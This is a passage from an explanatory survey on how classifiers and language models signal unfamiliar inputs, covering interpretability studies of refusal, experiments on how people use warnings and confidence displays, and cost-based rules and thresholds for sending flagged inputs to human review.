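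Steering with the unknown-name direction also made later parts of the network attend less to the name. These parts normally copy facts about a person or film from its name to the place where the answer begins.

The directions came from the model before chat fine-tuning, but they also changed the fine-tuned model's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. This fits Kang and colleagues' results well, since fine-tuning would only have to connect a recognition signal to the words "I don't know".

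### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a name in a question to refusing to answer. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. For a given question, they graphed which features raise or lower others, then checked the graph by changing some of those features in the original model.

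When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features behind this response. Other features, which are active in almost any conversation with the assistant, turn this group on, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this activation.

A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, and sometimes chess.

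The graph also suggests how some invented answers arise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although the model had no correct title to give. Strongly suppressing these features eventually produced a refusal. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the known-answer features were inactive and the model declined to name a paper.

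This is more informative than steering alone because it suggests which features act on which others. But Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published cases are successes. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

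### Whether models normally use these signals

Steering can push a network into states that no question would produce, so it may show only that a behaviour can be changed. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tests this. Che and Li first repeated Ferrando and colleagues' steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and refusals rose from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-name direction to a high value that it reaches naturally, at the name only. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. At the extreme value that steering produces, refusals rose by 12 points.

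Next, they paired each question about a known name with one about an unknown name and copied a direction's value from one question to the other. "Installing" a value means copying it from the unknown name to the known one, which should cause refusals, and "removing" it means the reverse. The table shows how much of the natural difference in refusal rates each change accounted for. Each dense direction is the average difference in network activity between known and unknown names.

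| Direction | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-name direction | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-name direction | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, dense direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the four figures for Ferrando and colleagues' directions is clearly different from zero. But the Llama result is good evidence that familiarity signals at their natural strength can cause refusals. Llama refused about 45 points more often for unknown names, and installing the direction's natural value reproduced about 40 of those points. Removing the direction had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. So the broad claim that familiarity affects the answer is better supported than the claim that one particular feature controls it.

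A signal can also be easy to detect but useless for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B. It perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, from 50 about real ones. But steering with the average difference between the two groups made the model refuse less often. This result may differ from Che and Li's partly because Galeone and colleagues measured the difference at the end of the question, while Che and Li measured theirs at the name.

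Kazei's experiments suggest that steering mostly affects how a response begins. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering made most responses that had been wrong answers begin with words typical of a refusal, but only about a third continued as real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words produced the same share of real refusals. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control whether the model attempts an answer, while the knowledge behind the answer seems to lie elsewhere.

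A detector's novelty score adds a warning to the image classifier's label, but the classifier still labels the airplane a "dog" if engineers switch the detector off. In a language model, however, changing the familiarity signal can turn a refusal into an invented answer, so an explanation of the output should include that signal. An explanation of the Karpathy answer that mentioned only deep learning would show why the model chose that title, but not why it failed to decline.

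### Newer models and harder tests

Brzezinka found signals that separate real from invented names in all twelve models he tested, from four families. Only Gemma-4-12B refused questions on its own. Steering along its familiarity direction could raise refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100% and lower them for unknown names from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B answered questions about obscure Polish names despite having such a signal, and its answers were almost always wrong, so a familiarity signal does not always lead a model to abstain.

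His results also suggest that the signal reflects exposure during training. He compared two models with versions trained further on Polish text. The correlation between the signal and page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other.

Signals that an answer will be wrong are less reliable than signals that a name is unknown. Several studies trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from a model's internal activity and found that they worked poorly on data unlike their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on different tasks relied on largely different features. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports performance close to random outside the training distribution, and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors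 trained in one domain failed in others. These detectors are also classifiers, so they can fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions, just as the cat-dog classifier fails on an airplane.

Kazei found one exception in Llama 3.2 3B, where such a classifier kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when he moved it between three sets of questions. He notes that Llama 3's developers fine-tuned it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. This may have strengthened the signal, but the models he compared differ in many other ways.

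Unfamiliarity also explains only some wrong answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests models on choices between two candidates, and separately tests them on the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that supports the right one. In one set of results, for a version of Claude, the model had answered both factual questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose wrongly. At most 5.5% of errors came from knowing neither fact. Even a perfect familiarity signal would not warn of an error when the model can state both facts but fails to combine them.

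## What people do when told that an input is unfamiliar

Because a detector's flag does not change the classifier's label, it helps only if the person who sees it acts differently, such as by rejecting a label they would otherwise have accepted. People may also treat unfamiliar cases differently without a flag, so this section starts with experiments that gave no warnings.

### Unfamiliar cases without a warning

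Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, asked crowdworkers to make predictions with help from simple linear classifiers. In two of the three tasks, participants used a defendant's record to predict whether the defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release (ICPSR) or reoffend within two years (COMPAS). In the third (BIOS), they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

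Liu and colleagues created unfamiliar cases by excluding defendants younger than 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS) and biographies shorter than 281 characters from training. Both exclusions create covariate shifts. The researchers chose the cut-offs to make the classifiers' accuracy fall as far as possible, so the drops may be larger than usual.

Each task had 1,296 participants in six equal groups, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help. The other five practised with the classifier's predictions and explanations, and three of them kept this help during the test. The table shows how accurate the unaided group and the classifier were.

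| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: classifier | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, all six groups did worse than the classifier alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases, the gap narrowed for almost every group. It was no longer statistically significant for the defendants, but people still did clearly worse than the classifier on the biographies. No group significantly outperformed the classifier on unfamiliar cases in any task.

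For the defendants, the gap narrowed because the classifier's accuracy fell more than people's did. In the ICPSR task, the classifier's accuracy fell by 13.4 percentage points and unaided people's by 5.0. The gap could narrow in this way even if people noticed nothing odd about the cases.

In the ICPSR task, Liu and colleagues found that participants agreed with the classifier less often on unfamiliar cases, particularly when its predictions were wrong. The researchers suggest that people seemed to recognise when the classifier was likely to be wrong. But the same pattern appeared in the groups that never saw its predictions during the test, who can't have been reacting to them. A simpler explanation is that participants' own opinions about young defendants differed from the classifier's. On the biographies, participants agreed with the classifier slightly more often when the text was unfamiliar,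 perhaps because a very short text gave them little information.

On unfamiliar cases in the ICPSR and BIOS tasks, seeing the classifier's predictions increased over-reliance. Participants who saw them agreed with the classifier's mistakes more often than unaided participants did. The predictions still made people more accurate overall on the BIOS biographies, which outweighed the over-reliance, but they did not significantly improve accuracy on the ICPSR defendants.

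Some groups had interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's age with a slider or delete words from a biography and see whether the prediction changed. People with interactive explanations were no more accurate than people with static ones and no better at resisting wrong predictions, though in both defendant tasks more of them found the help useful. They were also more likely to say they had relied on a defendant's age (ICPSR) or on race and sex (COMPAS).

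A pilot study with 15 students suggests why explanations had so little effect. Participants tended to overrule the classifier when the explanation clashed with their intuitions. One participant rejected a prediction because they thought a drug offence was minor. Such disagreements are about what matters in general, so they can arise as easily for a familiar defendant as for an unfamiliar one.

### Unusual apartments

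An explanation can also distract people from a visible warning sign. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a linear formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It worked well for ordinary apartments and explained 82% of the variation in prices, but it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

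The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model to help them estimate apartment prices. Two of these saw the model's formula with its numbers (the "clear" model), and the other two saw only its predictions. In each pair, one group's model used two features of the apartment and the other's used all eight, but the predictions were almost always the same. The fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments with the true prices revealed, everyone estimated the prices of twelve more, the last two of which had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

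On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one, though they would have done better by copying its predictions. On the first unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model did best. Those with a model lowered its prediction, but not by enough. People who saw the model's formula adjusted even less and made larger errors than those who used the model without seeing it.

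The researchers had invented the second unusual apartment, with its three bathrooms, so it had no true price. For this apartment, they measured how far people moved away from the model's inflated prediction, and people who could see the formula moved less. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The effect was modest. Judging by the test statistics, seeing the formula accounted for about 1% of the variation in how far people moved in the first experiment and about 3% in the second.

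There are at least two possible reasons for this. People may trust a formula more once they understand it, or they may be so busy reading it that they overlook the bathrooms. The two later experiments favour the second explanation. In the third, about 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before learning there was a model. People in the clear groups then corrected its mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that making an estimate first gave people a chance to notice the odd layout.

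The fourth experiment tested this directly by showing some participants extra text pointing out that an apartment had a peculiar configuration. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the error when they didn't see that text, but the difference between clear and hidden models essentially disappeared when they did.

This is fairly good evidence that a warning can undo the harm an explanation does by drawing attention away from the input. The warning probably worked so well because anyone can see why three bathrooms and one bedroom is odd, and can guess which way the price should move. This is an easy case, like the dog breeds that Adebayo and colleagues' participants could check by eye. A warning on a medical scan would probably help less.

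### The same adjustment everywhere

Suppose a model predicts a price of $1,000,000 for both an ordinary apartment and an unusual one. Given everything a careful person knows, the best estimates would be $980,000 and $780,000, so the right adjustments are −$20,000 and −$220,000. Someone who suspects the model's predictions are generally too high, but doesn't distinguish between the two apartments, might subtract $120,000 from both. Their estimate would then be $100,000 too low for the ordinary apartment and $100,000 too high for the unusual one.

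DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, call this naive adjusting. In symbols, let $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ be the best adjustments for typical and atypical cases, and let $a_{\text{in}}$ and $a_{\text{out}}$ be a person's actual adjustments. The person's distance from the best prediction is $|a_{\text{in}} - b_{\text{in}}|$ on a typical case and $|a_{\text{out}} - b_{\text{out}}|$ on an atypical one. Naive adjusting means that $a_{\text{in}}$ and $a_{\text{out}}$ are closer together than $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$. It can be partial. Someone who takes $60,000 off the ordinary apartment and $180,000 off the unusual one has noticed the difference but is still $40,000 away from the best prediction on each.

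The researchers tested this in an online experiment on numerical predictions. Some participants saw only typical cases, some saw only atypical ones, and some saw a mixture. Those who saw the mixture were, on average, 143% to 176% further from the best predictions than those who saw only one kind of case. So participants could cope with a model that was always unreliable, but they had difficulty changing how they treated it from one case to the next.

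A second experiment added two messages: a warning when a case had feature values unlike those in the training data, and an endorsement when the values were typical. The warning reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. The endorsement helped because naive adjusting causes errors on typical cases as well as unfamiliar ones, and it gave participants a reason not to, for example, take $120,000 off the prediction for an ordinary apartment.

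Even a 49% reduction would leave some of the problem. It would lower the 24 to 28 units in the first experiment to about 12 to 14, compared with 10 for people who saw only one kind of case. This comparison is rough because the percentages come from different experiments.

*Warnings and Endorsements* provides the most direct evidence that telling people about unfamiliar inputs improves their decisions, but its setting was favourable because the experimenters knew which cases were atypical and could make the messages accurate. The messages still helped in a third experiment, which included cases whose features lay only slightly outside the range of the training data. Accurate messages are harder to produce for images, because even the best detectors miss some unfamiliar pictures. Endorsing every picture a detector accepts would reassure people about the ones it missed too.

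A label also can't be adjusted by a small amount. Someone who sees "dog" under a picture of an airplane has to accept the label, replace it or set it aside. The closest thing to naive adjusting is doubting every label equally, for example by checking one picture in ten regardless of what it shows. A warning could plausibly help people direct those checks toward the errors, but we can't infer from the 35% how many wrong labels they would catch.

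### Confidence displays

A confidence figure also shows people when to be careful. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 participants, in five groups of about 50, to judge whether respondents to a Californian survey earned more or less than $80,000. Four of the groups had help from a model that was 80% accurate. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 respondents and learned after every decision whether it was right.

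One group of participants saw only the model's answer. A second group also learned that its overall accuracy was 80%, and a third group saw its confidence in each answer. For the fourth group, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the model made mistakes. The tree sorted the people the model assessed into categories, and participants saw how often the model had been right about people in the same category, next to its overall accuracy.

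The model was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these eight so that the figures would be helpful in four, with confidence or accuracy below 80%, and misleading in the other four, where the figures were high. The table shows the average scores and how likely participants were to follow the model when it was wrong. The last two columns come from the researchers' fitted equations, worked out for a 37-year-old (the average age) who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

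| What participants saw | Average score | Follows a wrong answer, misleading figure | Follows a wrong answer, helpful figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 85% | 61% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 88% | 69% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 94% | 49% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 91% | 47% |

(People who saw only the answer had no figure to mislead or help them, but they judged the same cases.)

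Seeing the model's confidence raised people's average score by 4.5 percentage points over having no model, or about two more correct answers out of 40. Their score was slightly above the 80% they would have reached by always copying the model. Most of the gain came from cases where the model was right, since the odds of following a right answer about doubled when people saw either kind of figure. People still followed about as many wrong answers overall, because they followed fewer of those with low confidence but more of those with high confidence.

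Behzad and colleagues interpret the results as showing that people's trust was slightly better calibrated when they saw the classifier's accuracy on similar cases instead of its confidence. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the group that saw confidence had the higher average score. It is safer to conclude that both displays had about the same effect.

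The people in this study all came from the same survey as the training data, so none of the cases was unfamiliar in the way an airplane is to a cat-dog classifier. But the misleading cases are a good stand-in for an airplane that the classifier labels "dog" with 97% confidence. A user who sees the 97% will probably accept the label more readily than one who sees no figure. If unfamiliar inputs often get high confidence, showing that confidence could make users over-rely on the classifier even more for those inputs, even while it improves their decisions about ordinary pets.

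Showing accuracy on similar cases instead of confidence would not solve this, because a decision tree puts every input into one of its groups, even an unfamiliar one. The display would then show the model's record on people in the same group, who may have little else in common with the case.

### What people learn from experience

Misleading confidence would matter less if people could learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 participants to predict when an AI system would be correct. The system's stated confidence was well calibrated for some participants and too high, too low or reversed for others. Reversed meant that the system was less likely to be correct when its confidence was high. Participants learned to correct for any distortion in all four conditions. Their success with the reversed signal is impressive because it contradicts the normal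 meaning of "confidence".

People who use a detector every day could learn how seriously to take its warnings if they see hundreds of them and later find out which inputs were really unfamiliar. But this learning depends on a stable relationship between the warnings and the outcomes. A classifier might be overconfident about airplanes and underconfident about drawings, for example, so what people learned from one would mislead them about the other. Unfamiliar inputs may also be too rare, or too different from one another, for people to learn much from them.

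A general warning doesn't require that kind of experience, or a detector. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that people adopt an AI system's biases less when they are warned that it may make mistakes. Such a warning could make people more careful, which helps with inputs that a detector misses. But it doesn't identify which inputs need that care, and the experiments on naive adjusting suggest that people find this the hard part. Someone who becomes equally suspicious of every label will reject more correct labels as well as more wrong ones.

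### Professionals

Most of these participants were members of the public working on unfamiliar tasks for a few minutes. Professionals know more about the cases, so they should be more likely to notice when something is wrong. But they also see many more cases, and may stop looking closely if the system is usually right.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who score sleep recordings for arousals. The human-AI teams took over a median of about 46% of the AI system's agreement with the reference scoring, but individual teams ranged from 10% to 78%. Some scorers accepted events that the system had wrongly marked, and some didn't correct the system enough. The teams usually didn't beat the system alone at identifying individual events, but they often did better on the clinically important counts when they used a transparent system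 to check finished work.

The study gives people's ability to cope with out-of-distribution recordings as one reason for keeping them involved. That is plausible, but the adoption figures don't test it because they don't separate familiar recordings from unfamiliar ones. They do show that scorers using the same design can differ widely in how much of the system's advice they adopt. A warning that is about right for a scorer who adopts 10% of the advice may be far too weak for one who adopts 78%.

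Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice either. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers who have studied safety-critical work since 2020, states that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. It also cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. This result and the popularity of the ineffective interactive explanations are good reasons not to judge a warning by asking its users whether it helped.

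These findings don't show how false alarms affect professionals. The 35% improvement comes from people who had good reason to believe the warnings. A scorer who has dismissed twenty mistaken warnings might well dismiss the next one without looking, but a single session with accurate warnings can't show how quickly that happens.

### Whether to show the label as well

Once a detector has flagged an input, the designer still has to decide whether to show the person the classifier's label. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) treats this choice as part of the design. In its workflow, one model makes a prediction, another decides whether to defer to a person, and what the person sees can depend on both. The paper argues that designers have to test the accuracy of the whole system with people in it, because they can't infer it from the model's accuracy alone.

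Hiding the model's prediction on an unfamiliar input would have helped people in the apartment experiment but hurt them in the biography experiment. With the one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, people who never saw the model's prediction made the smallest errors. With the short biographies, unaided people were right 68.4% of the time and the classifier 76.6%, and seeing the classifier's answers generally made people more accurate. The results differed because the classifier was still better than people at its task, while the price model had gone badly wrong.

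A plain warning that an input is unfamiliar doesn't tell people which of these situations they are in. For the cat-dog classifier, a drawing is like the biographies if the classifier usually gets drawings right, although most people need no help to recognise a cat. An airplane is worse than the apartment, because no small correction would make the label right. Hiding the label until the person has looked at the picture is a reasonable compromise. The idea comes from the third apartment experiment, in which people who first made their own estimates were better at correcting the clear model.

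Designers also have to decide how much detail to give. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes showing people fewer levels of an AI signal, with boundaries chosen to allow for biases in how people use it. A flag already reduces a novelty score to two levels. Using both warnings and endorsements can provide three, if cases in the middle get neither. That would avoid endorsing an input just because its score fell slightly below the warning threshold.

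Warnings, confidence figures and explanations are therefore poor substitutes for one another. If a classifier labels an airplane "dog" with 97% confidence, a heat map may keep the user's attention on the supposed dog, and the confidence figure is likely to make the label more persuasive. A correct warning makes the label less persuasive, although no participant in these experiments had to weigh a warning against a 97% confidence figure on the same screen. If the detector fails to flag the airplane as unfamiliar, the user sees the heat map and the confidence figure without a warning.

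## Turning a novelty score into human review

The designers of a system must decide what it should do at each value of the novelty score. The system can accept the classifier's label and act on it, or abstain and leave the input unlabeled. It can also defer, passing the input to a person who chooses the label, or fall back to an action that is safe whatever the input shows. Pomerleau's driving system, for example, slowed down when it could not reconstruct the road ahead.

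The best choice depends mainly on how much time there is. A photo-sorting service can leave the airplane unlabelled for weeks. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour can't wait for someone to study a picture, and a missing label doesn't determine whether it should brake, so it needs a fallback. Fallbacks have risks too, since a car that brakes for every odd shadow may cause a collision.

### When a review is worth its cost

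The standard rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 unit and a review costs $c$ units. Let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability that the most likely label for input $x$ is right. Accepting that label has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, while a review costs $c$ whatever the label is. The system should therefore ask for a review when $1 - p_{\max}(x) \ge c$, or equivalently when

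$$p_{\max}(x) \le 1 - c.$$

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form and also lets the cost vary from one input to another.

If a mislabelled pet costs $50 and a review costs $5, then $c$ is 0.1 and the system should accept labels whose probability is above 0.9. This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they mislabel 4% of the pictures, each review costs an average of $5 plus 4% of $50, or $7, and the threshold drops to 0.86.

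With only two labels, the higher probability is never below 0.5, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-label case with a review cost of $c = 0.2$. The system gives the positive label when its probability is above 0.8, gives the negative label when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a classifier's probabilities can be somewhat wrong without doing any harm, as long as they stay on the right side of each threshold.

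Probability estimates are often unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rejection rule assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which designers rarely have. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors and proposed several thresholds related to the classes.

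Separate thresholds would not help with the airplane that the cat-dog classifier labels "dog" with 97% confidence. Under Chow's rule, the expected cost of accepting this label is 3% of $50, or $1.50. That is less than the $5 cost of a review, so the system accepts the label. The true cost is $50, because neither label is right. A "dog" threshold strict enough to reject the airplane would also reject every real dog labeled with the same confidence.

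### Adding a novelty test to Chow's rule

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the best rule for rejecting inputs when a system receives both familiar and unfamiliar ones. Let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. The rule gives weights to three outcomes: $c_{\text{in}}$ to rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ to accepting an unfamiliar one, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ to accepting a wrong label for a familiar one.

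For any particular input, accepting the label adds

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-p_{\max}(x))\,P_{\text{in}}(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(x)$$

to the total expected cost, and rejecting the input adds $c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(x)$. The system should reject whenever accepting adds more. Dividing both sides by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the condition for rejection:

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-p_{\max}(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

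If there is no penalty for accepting unfamiliar inputs, the ratio drops out, leaving Chow's rule. Otherwise, the rule can reject an input however confident the classifier is. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$, the classifier's 97% confidence on the airplane picture contributes only $0.7 \times 0.03 = 0.021$ to the left-hand side, far below 0.1. But the rule still rejects the picture if it is more than about 0.4 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one.

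Low confidence can't replace the ratio, even if the classifier's probabilities are perfect for the classes it knows. Suppose one blurry picture has a 45% chance of showing a cat, a 45% chance of showing a dog and a 10% chance of showing an airplane. For another, the chances are 5%, 5% and 90%. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs gives 50–50 for both pictures. Narasimhan and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that every confidence threshold can disagree with the best rule.

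The best rule also depends on $P_{\text{out}}$, which nobody knows in advance. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two approximations. One uses only familiar data and combines any existing confidence and novelty scores. The other is trained on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a system already in use can draw from its own incoming data. However, this training can only cover the kinds of unfamiliar input that have already appeared.

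### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures and has an FPR95 of 25.8%, as Stoica and colleagues' counterfactual detector did with CIFAR-10. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar pictures, or 495. It catches 74 of the unfamiliar pictures and misses 26. Only 74 of the 569 flagged pictures, or 13%, are unfamiliar.

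In general, if a share $u$ of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the familiar ones, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{u\,(1-m)}{u\,(1-m) + (1-u)\,f}.$$

A detector that caught every unfamiliar picture at the same threshold would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its flags would be right. Most of the false alarms come from the large number of familiar pictures. With the original detector, about 1.5% of flags would be right if one picture in 1,000 were unfamiliar, rising to 62% if one in ten were.

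The flags are still informative even though only 13% of flagged pictures are unfamiliar. That is 13 times the rate among all pictures, and only about one in 360 of the 9,431 accepted pictures is unfamiliar. Some false alarms are also useful because they lead reviewers to familiar photographs that the classifier mislabeled. If it mislabels 2% of familiar photographs and the 495 false alarms are a random sample of those photographs, reviewers will find about ten such errors.

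### Fitting the threshold to the reviewers

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs. The table shows this trade-off for the same 10,000 pictures, assuming that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Familiar pictures accepted | False alarms | Unfamiliar pictures caught | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
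|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 84 | 1,074 | 8% |
| 95% | 495 | 74 | 569 | 13% |
| 99% | 99 | 49 | 148 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 21 | 31 | 68% |

At 30 seconds per picture, the 95% threshold creates almost five hours of work and the 99% threshold a little over one. Designers should choose between them by what the extra reviews would find. Moving from 99% to 95% adds about 421 reviews and catches 25 more unfamiliar pictures, or one for every 17 reviews. If an error costs $50 and a review $5, reviews pay for themselves only if at least one in ten prevents an error, so the 99% threshold is better. It is also the best of the four, although it lets 51 of the 100 unfamiliar pictures through.

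Extra reviews are easier to justify when errors are more serious. Accepting 90% of familiar inputs instead of 95% catches one more unfamiliar picture for every 49 extra reviews. That would be worthwhile if the picture were a medical scan and a mistake were 1,000 times as bad as an extra review. The common practice of accepting 95% of familiar inputs is useful for comparing detectors, but there is no reason to expect it to suit any particular job.

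The number of reviewers often determines how many inputs can be sent for review. Narasimhan and colleagues account for this by capping the share of inputs that the system may reject, then minimising the loss from errors within that cap. Unfamiliar images and ambiguous ones then share the same limited number of review places.

With a fixed threshold, the number of flags can exceed such a cap when the inputs change. If the share of unfamiliar pictures rose from 1% to 10%, the 95% threshold would produce 1,192 flags instead of 569. A much larger share of the flags would be correct, but reviewers with time for 600 would have to rush or leave about half unopened. Reviewing the highest scores first would help them use their time well, but the designers would still have to decide what to do with the rest.

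### When to automate and when to assist

Chow's rule usually assigns every review the same penalty, but people are better at some cases than others, and what a system shows them affects their work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this in an online fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised August 2026). Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

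In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. Let $V(x)$ be the share of statements they judged correctly when that probability was $x$. Someone who copied the AI would be right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$. The system should therefore decide by itself when $\max\{x, 1-x\}$ exceeds $V(x)$ and otherwise leave the decision to a person. If we ignore the reviewer's time, this is Chow's rule with a review penalty of $1 - V(x)$, the chance that the reviewer is wrong.

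When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added a lot. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI. People also put in less effort when the AI gave a confident rating, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

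In the second stage, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
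| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time, so automating the confident cases improved on both the AI alone and the people it assisted. Automation also cut the average time per statement from about 45 seconds, when participants decided everything with the AI's help, to about 20 seconds, counting automated statements as zero. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases made no significant difference, so the benefit on this task came from sending them the right cases.

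Involving people may help less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people. That policy would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

These results all depend on the AI's probabilities being calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate them with labelled cases, and repeat this if the data shift slowly. But the cat-dog classifier has no labelled airplanes to recalibrate with, and its 97% confidence is far from calibrated on them. A policy that automates confident cases would therefore let the airplane picture through without human review. A system using this policy should run its novelty test first and automate only inputs that pass. Its designers would also have to measure people's accuracy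 on flagged inputs separately, because $V(x)$ is based on familiar inputs.

### One strange input or a changing stream

A novelty score can also show that the inputs as a whole are changing, which engineers call drift. Drift is in one respect easier to detect than a single unfamiliar input, because many weak signals add up. If all 10,000 pictures were familiar, the detector in the example would raise about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the pictures were independent. With 100 unfamiliar pictures among them, it raises 569, which is more than three standard deviations above 500. An engineer could be fairly sure that something had changed, even though any one flagged picture would probably show an ordinary pet.

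Drift can also occur without any picture looking strange. Suppose a new phone camera sharpens every photograph slightly and raises each novelty score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of familiar pictures over the threshold would rise only from 5% to about 6%. But the average of 10,000 scores would move by ten times its standard error, so comparing averages would easily reveal the change.

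This sensitivity means that a drift alarm can go off when nothing is wrong, since the sharper pictures might be just as easy to classify. Engineers can check the classifier's accuracy by labelling a sample of the new pictures, then retrain it if its accuracy has fallen. Reviewing flags one by one would not fix a classifier that had become worse at everything. But a drift monitor would not detect a single airplane, because one picture hardly affects a count of 500.

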